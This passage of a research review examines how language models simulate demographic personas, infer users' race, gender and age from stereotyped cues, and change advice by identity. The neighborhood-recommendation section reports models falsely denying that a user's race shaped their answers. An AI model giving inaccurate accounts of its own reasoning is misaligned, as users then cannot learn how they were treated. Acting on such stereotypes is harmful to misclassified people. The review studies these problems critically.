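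The two newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, collapsed about as often as the older ones, which is decent evidence that a newer model doesn't automatically fix the problem. But the researchers ran these two models on only two survey waves, one about crime and personal worries and the other about science, and the models' three-identity tests left out party and religion. The results are therefore weak evidence about Black Republican women in particular.

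### Do real opinions add up?

The contest assumes that the opinions of real groups combine by addition. Suppose half the population supports a policy, with support 10 points lower among Black people and 20 points higher among Republicans. Adding these differences gives a prediction of 60 percent support among Black Republicans. If their actual support were far from 60 percent, it would be unfair to fault a model for not matching that prediction.

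As a check, Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran the same comparison on real people's steering vectors, using pairs of identities with at least 100 respondents. The sum beat both single identities in 44.4 percent of cases. Sampling noise also hurts the sum here, and even a perfectly additive population would have reached only 49.3 percent with samples of the same size. On the same cases, GPT-4o-mini reached 9.3 percent, while a perfectly additive model with the same noise would have reached 29.7 percent. This is the fairest comparison in the study because it scores people and the model by the same rule.

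Real groups also become more distinctive when they are defined by more identities. After correction for sampling noise, the average squared distance between a group's answers and the population's was 0.0082 for one identity, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three. The squared distance for three identities was therefore 2.5 times that for one, which is about 1.6 times in unsquared distance.

This doesn't conflict with addition. If each identity shifted opinion by the same amount in an unrelated direction, the squared distance would double with two identities and triple with three. The measured growth is a little slower than that, so it doesn't require any extra effect that only the combination has. (These are average answers to poll questions, which is a different matter from the discrimination that Crenshaw described.)

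The finding comes from multiple-choice questions in one country and one language. It may not hold for opinions in India or Brazil, or for what people write about their own lives.

### Race and religion disappear most

When the models collapsed a pair of identities into one, they often dropped the one with the larger effect on real opinion. They kept it 53 to 58 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 to 52 percent.

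Models underweighted race the most. Pooled over the five models with full coverage, they kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than its influence on real opinion warranted, and religion 5.0 points less often. They kept gender, which had the weakest influence, 12.5 points too often. Even in the wave about racial issues, they kept race 11.4 points less often than warranted. They still kept every attribute, including race, in roughly half of its contests, almost regardless of how much it mattered.

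GPT-4o-mini's personas were especially likely to lose minority identities. Black identity showed up in their answers 19 percentage points less often than it should have, Hispanic identity 22 points less often and Jewish identity 23 points less often, while White identity showed up 16 points too often. Party explained the shift in a persona's answers better than race did 73 percent of the time. A pollster who asks for a Black Republican therefore runs a considerable risk of getting the answers of a generic Republican.

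In two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, most of the loss comes from pretraining rather than from safety training, which companies use to make their models careful about race and religion. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the pretrained and tuned versions of each model using the same prompt. In Llama, the shortfall for race was already 10.8 points before tuning, and tuning changed it by only 0.6 points. Religion showed the same pattern, and so did Mistral. The experiment could have missed a shift of a few points, and outsiders can't repeat it on closed models because the pretrained versions are not public.

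Memorization is another possible cause, but the evidence points against it. Tables of how Pew's respondents answered by race or by party are public, while tables for combinations of identities are rare, so a model that had memorized the tables might repeat the closest one. In that case, collapse should be most common where the model is most accurate about single identities, but it happened in 78 to 79 percent of cases whether that accuracy was low, medium or high. The cause is still unknown, and researchers haven't yet checked whether the second identity is missing from the models' activations or present but underused.

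A later study with a different design also points to race and religion. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave models a real respondent's answers to eight other questions and up to 15 recorded attributes. In the main tests, eleven open models made groups look more alike than they are. The models kept differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes toward government and inequality. These errors were most pronounced for religious affiliation and ethnic origin.

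By contrast, models can overemphasize race when they write free text. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,512 personas written by models with responses written by people, and found that the models put far too much emphasis on racial markers. The same model could have both problems. A simulated Denise might mention being Black in every paragraph and still choose the answers of an average Republican on a questionnaire. *Invisible Influences* (Arimanda and Muthiah, 2026) also tested personas with several identities but included no single-identity personas for comparison, so its results can't show what the combination contributed.

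### Are unusual combinations harder?

Because Black Republicans are rare, models might simulate them especially badly. Earlier studies of free text predicted this, and *The Personality Trap* (2026) repeats the concern that unlikely combinations of traits amplify bias.

At first, the Pew data seemed to agree. Errors were largest for combinations such as Black Republicans and Republican atheists, the rarest of which occur about a seventh as often as they would if the two identities were unrelated. But rare groups also have few survey respondents, so the "real" answers are themselves uncertain. Even a perfect simulation would appear to be wrong by about

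$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\sum_i \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)},$$

where $n$ is the number of respondents and $p_i$ the true share choosing answer $i$. With thirty respondents and four equally popular answers, this comes to 0.13. With a thousand respondents it would be 0.02.

For Republican atheists, the apparent error of 0.277 consisted of 0.099 expected noise and 0.178 genuine error. That genuine error was lower than the average for typical profiles. After Rennard and Xypolopoulos subtracted the noise for all profiles, unusual combinations did no worse than common ones. In groups of at least 100 people, where noise matters much less, rarity and error were essentially unrelated.

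So a pollster can't avoid the problem by simulating only typical people. The predictions may still hold for free text, where a persona has more room to become a caricature than on a multiple-choice form.

### Most of the error comes from single identities

Collapse sounds like the main reason why these simulations are inaccurate, but it isn't. For pairs of identities, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 0.238. The researchers tried to repair it by taking the model's own answers for each identity and adding them properly:

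$$\hat{p}_{AB} = \hat{p}_A + \hat{p}_B - \hat{p}_{\text{pop}}.$$

The error rose slightly, to 0.247. With the real survey results for each identity in the same formula, it fell to 0.062. The model's representations of Black people and of Republicans were already so inaccurate that combining them correctly didn't help.

(The 0.062 is flattering, because Black Republicans are also among the Black respondents and the Republicans whose answers went into the formula. With separate halves of the sample, the error was 0.106, which was still below the 0.134 that sampling noise alone would produce.)

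GPT-5.5's error was 34 to 38 percent lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the same data, but it collapsed personas just as often. Newer models can therefore become more accurate without learning to combine identities. Some of the remaining error may come from the prompts, which gave no date even though opinions have changed since 2017. The missing date affects the accuracy figures more than the contest, because the contest compares a model's errors with one another.

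A pollster who has real answers from a few hundred Black respondents and a few thousand Republicans will probably learn more about Black Republicans by adding the two groups' shifts than by using a persona. Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend comparing personas with multilevel regression and poststratification, a standard statistical method that estimates small groups' answers using data from larger groups.

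### Too much variety or too little?

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that GPT-4o-mini's simulated groups disagreed among themselves more than real groups did. This seems to contradict the persona study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, in which simulated members of a group were too much alike. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally common. Simulated people refused to answer several times as often as real people, which accounted for about half of the excess. The rest appeared no matter how many identities the personas had. The researchers conclude that flattening happens between groups and not within them.

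That conclusion is too broad, because how much the answers vary depends on how researchers ask the question. In the earlier study, a model answered as one person 100 times and could give the majority's view every time. GPT-4o-mini instead had to describe 1,000 people at once. If it estimated that 60 percent of a group supported school vouchers, it could report 600 supporters and 400 others. If that estimate was uncertain, it could make the split more even.

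*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested six models on the same questions in two ways, measuring the probabilities with which they chose each answer and the distributions of answers they stated. With entropy scaled from 0 to 1, the models' choices averaged 0.32, their stated distributions 0.85, and real people's answers 0.75. On a question with two options, those values would correspond to splits of about 94/6, 72/28 and 79/21. The same model can thus produce too little variety when it chooses an answer and too much when it states a distribution.

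Other studies fit this account. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulated respondents' answers to the World Values Survey had only about a quarter of the spread of real answers. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos had some models play one person at a time, the answers were more concentrated than the stated distributions. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that written reasoning narrows the answers further, apparently because it commits the model to a single justification.

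Stated distributions also tend to be more accurate than simulated ones, as Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) called this difference the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the gap in most general-purpose models, but models trained specifically on human behavior tended to do better when simulating.

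Too little variety within groups can also exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other support vouchers. Group membership then explains 4 percent of the variation in answers. If every simulated person gives their group's majority answer, group membership explains all of the variation.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found this kind of exaggeration in four models. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among respondents to a US survey, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the simulated answers. Some exaggeration remained when the models stated probabilities for every option, so uniform answers can't be the only cause. Part of the exaggeration may come from models giving too much weight to politics.

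Asking a model for the distribution of a group's answers still leaves two problems. Liu and colleagues found that for 37 percent of World Values Survey questions, the most common answer in a model's stated distribution differed from the answer the model was most likely to give when playing a member of the group. A model may therefore estimate Black Republicans' opinions well but still answer differently when playing a Black Republican. The second problem is that changing how the model is asked doesn't restore an identity it has ignored. In the five model families that Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested in more than one way, a single identity won 75 to 83 percent of contests whether they had the model describe 1,000 people, had it play one person at a time, or read its answer probabilities directly.

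## Can models tell which groups a user belongs to?

A pollster who simulates Denise tells the model which groups she belongs to. When Denise uses the model herself, she may never mention them and just ask how to word a letter to an insurer, what to cook after choir practice or whether a nursing course is worth the money. It is hard to tell whether a model guesses her sex, race or party from such messages, because it may guess without saying so, or guess only because somebody asked.

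### Ways to detect a guess

The simplest method is to ask the model. *Reading Between the Prompts*, by Neplenbroek and colleagues, uses both direct questions ("What is my race?") and indirect ones, such as a request for a story about the user at a festival from their culture. Models often respond to the direct question by saying they have no access to personal data, but they may still have an estimate. Indirect questions avoid most refusals, but a model can answer them without mentioning any group.

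A linear probe computes a score for each group $g$ from the model's activations $h$, using learned weights, and picks the group with the highest score:

$$z_g = w_g \cdot h + b_g.$$

Researchers fit a probe's weights on text where they know the right answer. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on introductions such as "Hi, I'm a Hispanic woman" and on introductions that revealed no demographic information, so that a probe could also output "no information".

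Probing also requires choosing where in the text to read the activations, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that inferences about the user don't occur at any fixed position. Neplenbroek and colleagues added an unfinished sentence, "I think the race of this user is", to the end of the conversation and read the activations there. This gives the probe a fixed position, but the added sentence may itself prompt the model to make a guess it wouldn't otherwise have made.

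The same sentence can be used for a test that needs no training. Surprisal is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a label as the next word, and the label with the lowest surprisal counts as the guess. This test always produces a guess, even without evidence. After conversations about topics such as bread, water and watching movies, the guess was "Black" in 98 percent of Gemma 2's conversations and "White" in 99.6 percent of Llama 3.1's. Only changes from this baseline are meaningful, and counting guesses can hide them. If the probability of "Hispanic" rises from 0.02 to 0.20 while "White" falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the surprisal of "Hispanic" drops from 3.9 to 1.6, but the guess is still "White".

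None of these methods shows that the estimate affects ordinary answers. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), for example, the models' internal representation of users' expertise changed when users stated their race or gender, but the measured property of the answers did not. Socioeconomic status did affect the answers. Only an intervention on the estimate itself can show whether it changes what the model writes.

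A model may still be biased even if researchers find no internal estimate of a user's group. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) traced biased predictions based on people's names to internal features that respond to formal, academic and technical language, and found no explicit recognition of ethnic name patterns.

### Conversations with planted stereotypes

For their main experiment, Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates, covering 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. In each, a simulated user introduced themselves and then asked for advice six times, on topics such as a hobby or a favorite food like miso soup. The 404 stereotypical items came from social science articles and an existing bias test, while control conversations used neutral items. The researchers found no suitable stereotypes for non-binary people, so this group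 appears only as a stated identity.

The table shows how often a probe assigned the user to a group at the end of the conversation when the user had not stated any identity. The first number is for neutral items and the second for items stereotypical of that group.

| Stereotypes about | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | OLMo 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 7 → 99 | 0 → 25 | 0 → 0 |
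| Black people | 28 → 87 | 0 → 13 | 0 → 0 |
| Hispanic people | 0 → 89 | 0 → 54 | 0 → 5 |
| White people | 8 → 26 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Women | 36 → 93 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 0 |
| Men | 61 → 72 | 0 → 11 | 2 → 11 |
| Children | 100 → 100 | 90 → 95 | 1 → 36 |
| Teenagers | 0 → 42 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 1 |
| Adults aged 20–64 | 0 → 11 | 0 → 12 | 0 → 9 |
| Adults over 64 | 0 → 21 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 |
| People with high incomes | 19 → 66 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
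| People with low incomes | 77 → 86 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

These conversations have no real author, so a "correct" guess only means that the model followed the stereotype. The table is evidence of associations but doesn't measure how often they are right.

Gemma's probe classified every user as a child even after neutral conversations, so its 100 percent rate after conversations about childish hobbies isn't evidence that the hobbies had an effect. OLMo seems almost unaffected, but its probes also failed to track identities that users had stated outright, and its surprisal results did shift. After stereotypically female topics, the share of conversations in which "female" had the lowest surprisal rose from 16 to 74 percent, although OLMo's probe never chose "female".

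When the user asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2.4 percent of answers. Indirect questions revealed more, but the strength of the internal signal did not reliably predict how much. Gemma's probe chose "Asian" in 99 percent of the relevant conversations, but only 0.2 percent of Gemma's indirect answers mentioned Asian identity alone. For Llama, the corresponding figures were 25 percent and 26 percent. Gemma's 0.2 percent is probably too low, because the keyword count missed some cases, such as a story about Lunar New Year that never used the word "Asian".

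### When hobbies contradict a stated identity

A user's statement that she is Black is much better evidence of her race than her taste in food. To test whether models give such statements more weight, the researchers had simulated users state one identity and then discuss interests stereotypical of another.

In Gemma, the probe often classified users by their stereotyped interests rather than their stated race or ethnicity. It classified 97 percent of self-described Black users as Black after stereotypically White topics, but only 24 percent after stereotypically Hispanic topics, with all or nearly all of the rest classified as Hispanic. It classified White users with stereotypically Asian interests as White 32 percent of the time and as Asian 68 percent of the time. The probe matched stated income much more reliably, at least 83 percent of the time.

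In all three models, gender was harder to detect after users discussed topics stereotypically associated with another gender. Llama's probe recognized 91 percent of self-described women after neutral topics but 55 percent after stereotypically male ones. For men who discussed stereotypically female interests, recognition fell from 93 to 61 percent. The probe still recognized Black users at least 99 percent of the time.

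The probe did worst on non-binary users in Gemma, recognizing only 37 percent of them after stereotypically female topics and 27 percent after stereotypically male ones. Some of this error also appeared in Gemma's indirect answers, which treated non-binary users as women 26 percent of the time after stereotypically female topics, compared with about 14 percent after neutral ones.

### What models associate with names and jobs

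The associations extend beyond hand-picked foods and hobbies. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on 2,500 prompts in which users stated their gender, race and class. Each prompt also mentioned someone from a different group, such as a poor user's rich neighbor, so that the probes would learn to track the user and not just the words. They then applied the probes to users who gave only a name, a job or a preference.

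In Magistral 24B, the probes separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.989, meaning that, given one name of each kind, the probe ranks the two correctly about 99 percent of the time. The AUC for separating surnames most common among Black Americans from those most common among White Americans was 0.984. For jobs, the gender score rose with the share of women in the occupation, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.87 in the three larger models. Class scores followed wages less closely, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.70.

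One of the four models, OLMo 2 1B, has public training data. When women made up a larger share of the people described doing a job in that data, the model tended to associate the job more strongly with women (a correlation of 0.80). We would expect this if models learn these associations from text, but a correlation can't establish that they do.

A model that infers gender from occupation alone will classify a male nurse as a woman, even if its score for the occupation is accurate.

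Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the models use these directions by shifting the activations along them. Shifting along the race direction changed the models' guesses about whether a user's parents came from France or Nigeria. This shows that the direction influences answers to questions about identity, but it doesn't show that it influences advice about a nursing course.

In a test closer to ordinary advice, the researchers asked GPT-5 to choose between two jobs. It refused more than 98 percent of requests when users described themselves as a man or a woman. When its memory instead contained a sport that men stereotypically play, it answered, and it picked the stereotypically male job 83 percent of the time. It picked that job less often when the sport was associated with women. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-5 infers gender and acts on it, but it may associate the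 sports with the jobs directly, such as boxing with carpentry. Editing GPT-5's activations could distinguish these explanations, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that.

### Guessing from a neutral question

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) removed even these cues. They gave 18 models 212 questions such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" and asked for the question writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education. Models could answer "unknown", which the researchers considered the only acceptable response.

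GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Model size made no consistent difference. Some models guessed certain attributes much more often than others, such as Qwen2.5-72B, which guessed education for more than 95 percent of questions but seldom guessed race or gender. Across models, the author was usually assumed to be male, White, well-off, urban and educated. Guesses of "female" clustered in questions about care, hospitality and travel planning. Models usually gave a reason for guessing "female", but might justify "male" only as a neutral assumption.

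The prompt gave models step-by-step instructions for inferring demographics, so the results measure their willingness to guess when instructed, not whether they would guess on their own. Instructing them to abstain eliminated most of the guesses. There were no real authors to check the guesses against. The term "neutral" is also debatable, since people who take cruises may well be richer than average.

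Panda and colleagues tested whether models infer a user's gender without being asked to. They compared a model's ordinary answer with its answers when the user was identified as a man or as a woman. The ordinary answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 mini had guessed "male", the distance was 0.93 to the man's version and 0.96 to the woman's. But an answer on a stereotypically male topic may need less rewording for a man, which would produce the same result even if the model had not inferred gender while answering.

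Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, also found evidence of a default user, using a method that didn't require models to name a group openly. They averaged the internal user representations of three open models over real conversations and adversarial prompts. The average user came out as male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though with low confidence.

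### Guesses about real people

Measuring how often a model guesses correctly requires real users whose demographics are known. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. They used Llama-3.3-70B to remove messages in which users described their own demographics, and then to guess each user's demographics from the remaining messages.

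They scored the guesses with $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ (the share of guesses of a group that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of the group's members that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For women, precision was 0.76 and recall 0.50, giving an $F_1$ of 0.61 when calculated from the unrounded values. The weighted $F_1$, which averages the groups' scores in proportion to their size, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the largest group would score 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23, respectively. A conventional classifier trained on vocabulary, style and topics reached 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, so the language model was only slightly better for age.

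The averages hide large differences between groups. The next table shows the share of each group that the model identified correctly from the first quarter of each history and from the full history.

| Group | Users | First quarter (%) | Whole history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 90 | 89 |
| Women | 360 | 46 | 50 |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 52 | 69 |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 57 | 51 |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 38 | 35 |
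| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| India | 456 | 85 | 95 |
| Brazil | 205 | 94 | 81 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 66 | 75 |
| Pakistan | 190 | 41 | 53 |

The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It never correctly identified anyone aged 45 or over from a whole history. In a smaller group of Indian users who also donated Google and YouTube data, it failed to identify anyone in that age group from any of the four kinds of record, so the problem isn't specific to chat.

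Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with young people. For example, it placed users over 45 who discussed 3D modeling software in younger age brackets. Brazilians were easier to identify because many wrote in Portuguese, a clue to nationality that relies little on stereotype.

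The Western stereotype explains only some of the errors about country. The model got the country wrong for 140 Nigerian and Pakistani users, but it named the United States or the United Kingdom 113 times in the whole sample. The precision for India implies that it also misidentified about sixty people from the other countries as Indian.

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its guess. The prompts could have contributed to the errors, since the only sample answer was "Male" in the gender prompt and "18-24" in the age prompt. Still, the errors fit the stereotypes about gender and age well. A newer model might make fewer of them than Llama-3.3-70B, which is well behind the current frontier.

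### Why the evidence seems to conflict

Planted cues can produce near-certain guesses, while Neplenbroek and colleagues found in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* that Kimi K2.6 beat majority guessing on only two of seven attributes from one real conversation. Long histories fall somewhere in between. Much of this follows from how evidence adds up. If clues $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are independent within each group, the odds that a user belongs to group $A$ instead of $B$ are

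$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(c_i \mid A)}{P(c_i \mid B)}.$$

Suppose the two groups are equally common. The templated conversations contain six clues that all point the same way. If each clue is twice as common in group $A$, the odds that the user belongs to $A$ become 64 to 1, a probability of 98 percent. A real conversation might contain only one clue that is 1.2 times as common in $A$, which raises the probability from 50 to 55 percent. Twenty-five such clues would raise it to 99 percent.

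Real clues are rarely independent, however. A woman who writes software may ask about Linux hundreds of times, but those questions are mostly evidence of her job. A model that treats each one as new evidence that she is a man will become more confident without becoming more accurate. This could help explain why giving the model four times as much history raised its accuracy for women only from 46 to 50 percent.

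Models may also represent planted cues differently from the cues in real conversations. Probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on planted cues scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar examples, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations. Probes trained on real conversations scored about 0.7 there. The comparison is imperfect because the labels for real conversations were the model's own answers to a multiple-choice question about the user. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a probe that works on "Hi, I'm a Hispanic woman" will work on Denise's letter to her insurer.

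### Who gets misread

Models mostly misclassify people who don't behave as the models expect of their group. In the search histories, Zaman and Garimella found errors for women who searched for motorcycles, whiskey or technical certifications, and for men who searched for romantic Bollywood songs or crafts. Models' expectations also favor some groups by default. A model that assumes a user is a man unless there is evidence otherwise will misclassify women whose data doesn't provide that evidence.

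Correct statistics would reduce the number of errors a model makes, but the remaining errors would still fall on people whose clues are more common in another group. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people who ask about Linux are men. If that question is the only clue, the best guess is always "man", which is right for the 80 men and wrong for all 20 women.

Denise is in that position for politics. A model might infer from her choir and surname that she is Black, and from her race that she isn't a Republican. This reasoning could be right about most Black users, but it would be wrong about every Black Republican.

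## Do a user's identity cues change the answers they get?

If a model wrongly guesses that Denise is a Democrat, the guess harms her only if it changes an answer. Researchers test for this by asking the same question and varying only the cue to the user's identity. The method is older than chatbots. Fair-housing groups send a Black buyer and a White buyer with similar means to the same real estate agent and compare the homes the agent shows them.

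### Changing only a first name

An early large study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), found very little harmful stereotyping based on users' names. It tested six of OpenAI's own models by replaying the opening messages of real chats with the user's first name changed. A language model compared the answers in pairs and judged whether the difference reinforced a harmful stereotype. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the name stays the same, so by chance Mary might get advice about nursing and John about becoming a doctor. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of the reverse pattern from the rate of the stereotypical one.

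By this net measure, fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs showed a harmful gender stereotype. The rate was higher for open-ended requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 percent when it wrote stories, while the other models stayed below 1 percent on every type of task. Answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. Reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards preferred answers, reduced the biases by a factor of roughly 3 to 12.

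All six models are old, and a first name is a weak cue. Swapping names also can't measure the effect of differences in what people ask about or how they write. The results for race are less certain than those for gender, because the model's judgments about race agreed less with human raters' judgments.

### Universities and neighborhoods

Stronger cues had much larger effects. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models from 2024 with about 120,000 synthetic requests that asked for five universities or five neighborhoods. The requests included ordinary constraints, such as test scores or a monthly budget. Some gave no hint of the user's race. Others used grammar from a dialect associated with a racial group, mentioned an activity or organization associated with one, or ended with a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black."

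The researchers then looked up who lives or studies in the recommended places. The table shows the average percentage of residents who shared the user's race in the neighborhoods that GPT-4o recommended in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago.

| User's race | No cue | Dialect | Association | Explicit statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 10.6 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 15.2 |
| Black | 12.5 | 12.5 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
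| Hispanic | 35.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 47.1 |
| White | 39.2 | 38.1 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

University recommendations showed a similar pattern. The universities GPT-4o recommended to Black users were on average 9.4 percent Black with no cue, 9.5 percent with dialect, 14.0 percent with an association and 27.6 percent with an explicit statement. Across the models, the effect of dialect was small and often not significant.

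The effect of associations is harder to interpret. The researchers collected them by asking each model what was "stereotypically associated" with a group, so they chose cues the models were especially likely to react to. A model may also respond to an association without guessing the user's race. If someone volunteers with an organization in Black neighborhoods, the model might recommend places nearby simply because the person volunteers there.

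The recommendations for users who stated their race were also repetitive. Kantharuban and colleagues measured variety by entropy, scaled from 0 (no variety) to 1. GPT-4o's recommendations to Black users scored 0.49, while the distribution of Black residents across the three cities' neighborhoods scored 0.77. Llama 3.1 70B's recommendations scored 0.11, and the neighborhoods it recommended to Black users contained only 7.8 percent of the cities' Black residents.

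Some narrowing is reasonable, since an adviser is supposed to pick good places rather than match where people actually live. All seven models gave Black users less varied lists than White users, but Black residents are also more concentrated in real life. GPT-4o's lists had about 64 percent of the real-life variety for Black users and 63 percent for White users. Llama 3.1 70B's had 14 and 25 percent, so it flattened its recommendations more for Black users than for White users.

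The models' explanations also differed, even when only the dialect changed. They were more likely to mention lenient admissions to Hispanic users and part-time work to Black users. This evidence is weaker because the researchers ranked words by how distinctive they were for each group, and the rankings also include meaningless words such as "massive" and "got".

*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the city also matters. The researchers asked seven models for zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. For a family home in Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directed Black buyers to majority-Black South Side areas, which often scored poorly on income, employment and similar measures. They directed other buyers with the same preferences mostly to the North Side. In Houston, adding preferences to the request reversed the usual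 pattern for Black buyers. The study is newer, but its models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so it can't show how current models behave.

### The default user and the missing disclosure

In the table, the recommended neighborhoods change a lot when a Black user states her race but hardly change when a White user does. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the models' default recommendations suit White users best, so other users have to reveal more about themselves to get results that fit them equally well. Samad and colleagues report that a 2024 audit of GPT-4's housing advice also found that the model's default recommendations most resembled those for White users.

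Unequal shares alone would be poor evidence for this, because the racial shares of a neighborhood add up to 100 percent and no list can have a high share of every group. The change when users state their race is more informative. In the other models, saying "I am White" raised the White share by at most about five points. (This excludes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's neighborhoods, because the published figures for its cued requests duplicate those for universities.) This doesn't prove that the models assume the user is White, since they may treat Whiteness as irrelevant, but a White user gets much the same list whether or not they state their race.

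After each list of recommendations, the researchers asked, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The models usually answered yes if a non-White user had stated their race, but at most 7.7 percent of the time when the cue was implicit. When GPT-4o answered no to Black users, the neighborhoods it had recommended were still 15.9 percent Black on average, compared with 12.5 percent without any cue. Most models showed some difference of this kind for non-White users, though GPT-4o mini's university recommendations for Black users did not (11.18 versus 11.17 percent).

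These averages show that some of the denials are false, but not which ones. The false denials aren't necessarily deceptive, because a model asked about its earlier answer can reread the conversation but may not have reliable access to the computation that produced the list. Either way, a user like Denise can't reliably find out by asking the model.

### Advice after a real conversation

Synthetic prompts can exaggerate cues that are faint in ordinary conversations. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used 8,011 real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people who had reported their demographics. They placed each conversation before a fixed set of questions whose right answers shouldn't depend on the user's identity. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to answer with yes, no or a dollar figure.

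| Question | Compared with White users | Compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Should I seek medical care? | "Yes" more often for most non-White groups, less often for people of mixed ethnicity | "Yes" less often for non-binary users (Qwen3) |
| Is the law on my side? | More favorable to Black users, less favorable to people of mixed ethnicity (Qwen3) | More favorable to women and non-binary users (Llama 3) |
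| Am I eligible for this benefit? | Less consistent than the gender differences | "Yes" less often for women and non-binary users |
| Politically charged facts | More liberal for Hispanic users, more conservative for Black users | More liberal for women and non-binary users |
| What salary should I ask for? | Lower for non-White users | Higher for women (Llama 3) and non-binary users (Qwen3) |

Older users got less encouragement to see a doctor, more conservative answers and lower salary figures.

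Most of these differences are small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. For the yes-or-no questions, the differences by gender and ethnicity were about 0.1 log-odds or less, and a shift of 0.1 would raise a probability from 50 to 52.5 percent. Yet in some domains, more than half of the questions showed a statistically significant difference between men and women or between Black and White users. With thousands of conversations, a test can detect very small shifts. The researchers also chose the versions of the medical and legal questions that each model was most uncertain about, which made its answers unusually easy to change.

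The study didn't isolate the effect of language, although its title attributes the differences to the way people talk. Some users may have stated their identity outright, and people chose different topics. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, and the analysis of ethnicity didn't control for region. The political result for Black users is therefore weak evidence about how these models would treat Denise in Georgia.

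### A profile in memory

An assistant with a long memory may have a profile of a user who asks about somebody else. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a profile affects a model's understanding of other people's emotions. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, whatever the user's circumstances. The study removed questions that human annotators flagged as having answers that might reasonably vary with demographics, which left 33 questions.

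The researchers wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 user profiles. In one pair, the advantaged user was a full professor at Stanford and the disadvantaged user was an adjunct at a regional university. They gave these profiles to 15 models as stored memory. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
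|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Fang and colleagues emphasize that several strong models did better for advantaged users. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost almost 11 points when given an advantaged profile and less than 3 more when given a disadvantaged one. Most of its loss may come from irrelevant information distracting the model, whoever the user is. DeepSeek-R1's results are better evidence of social bias, because the gap between its two profiles is larger than its loss from the advantaged one. Separating the two effects properly would require a control memory of similar length that doesn't describe the user's social position.

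*Remembered as Brief* (2026) shows why that control matters. In its experiment, Gemini left out decision-critical information in 16 percent of its answers, and a long memory by itself raised that share to 40 percent.

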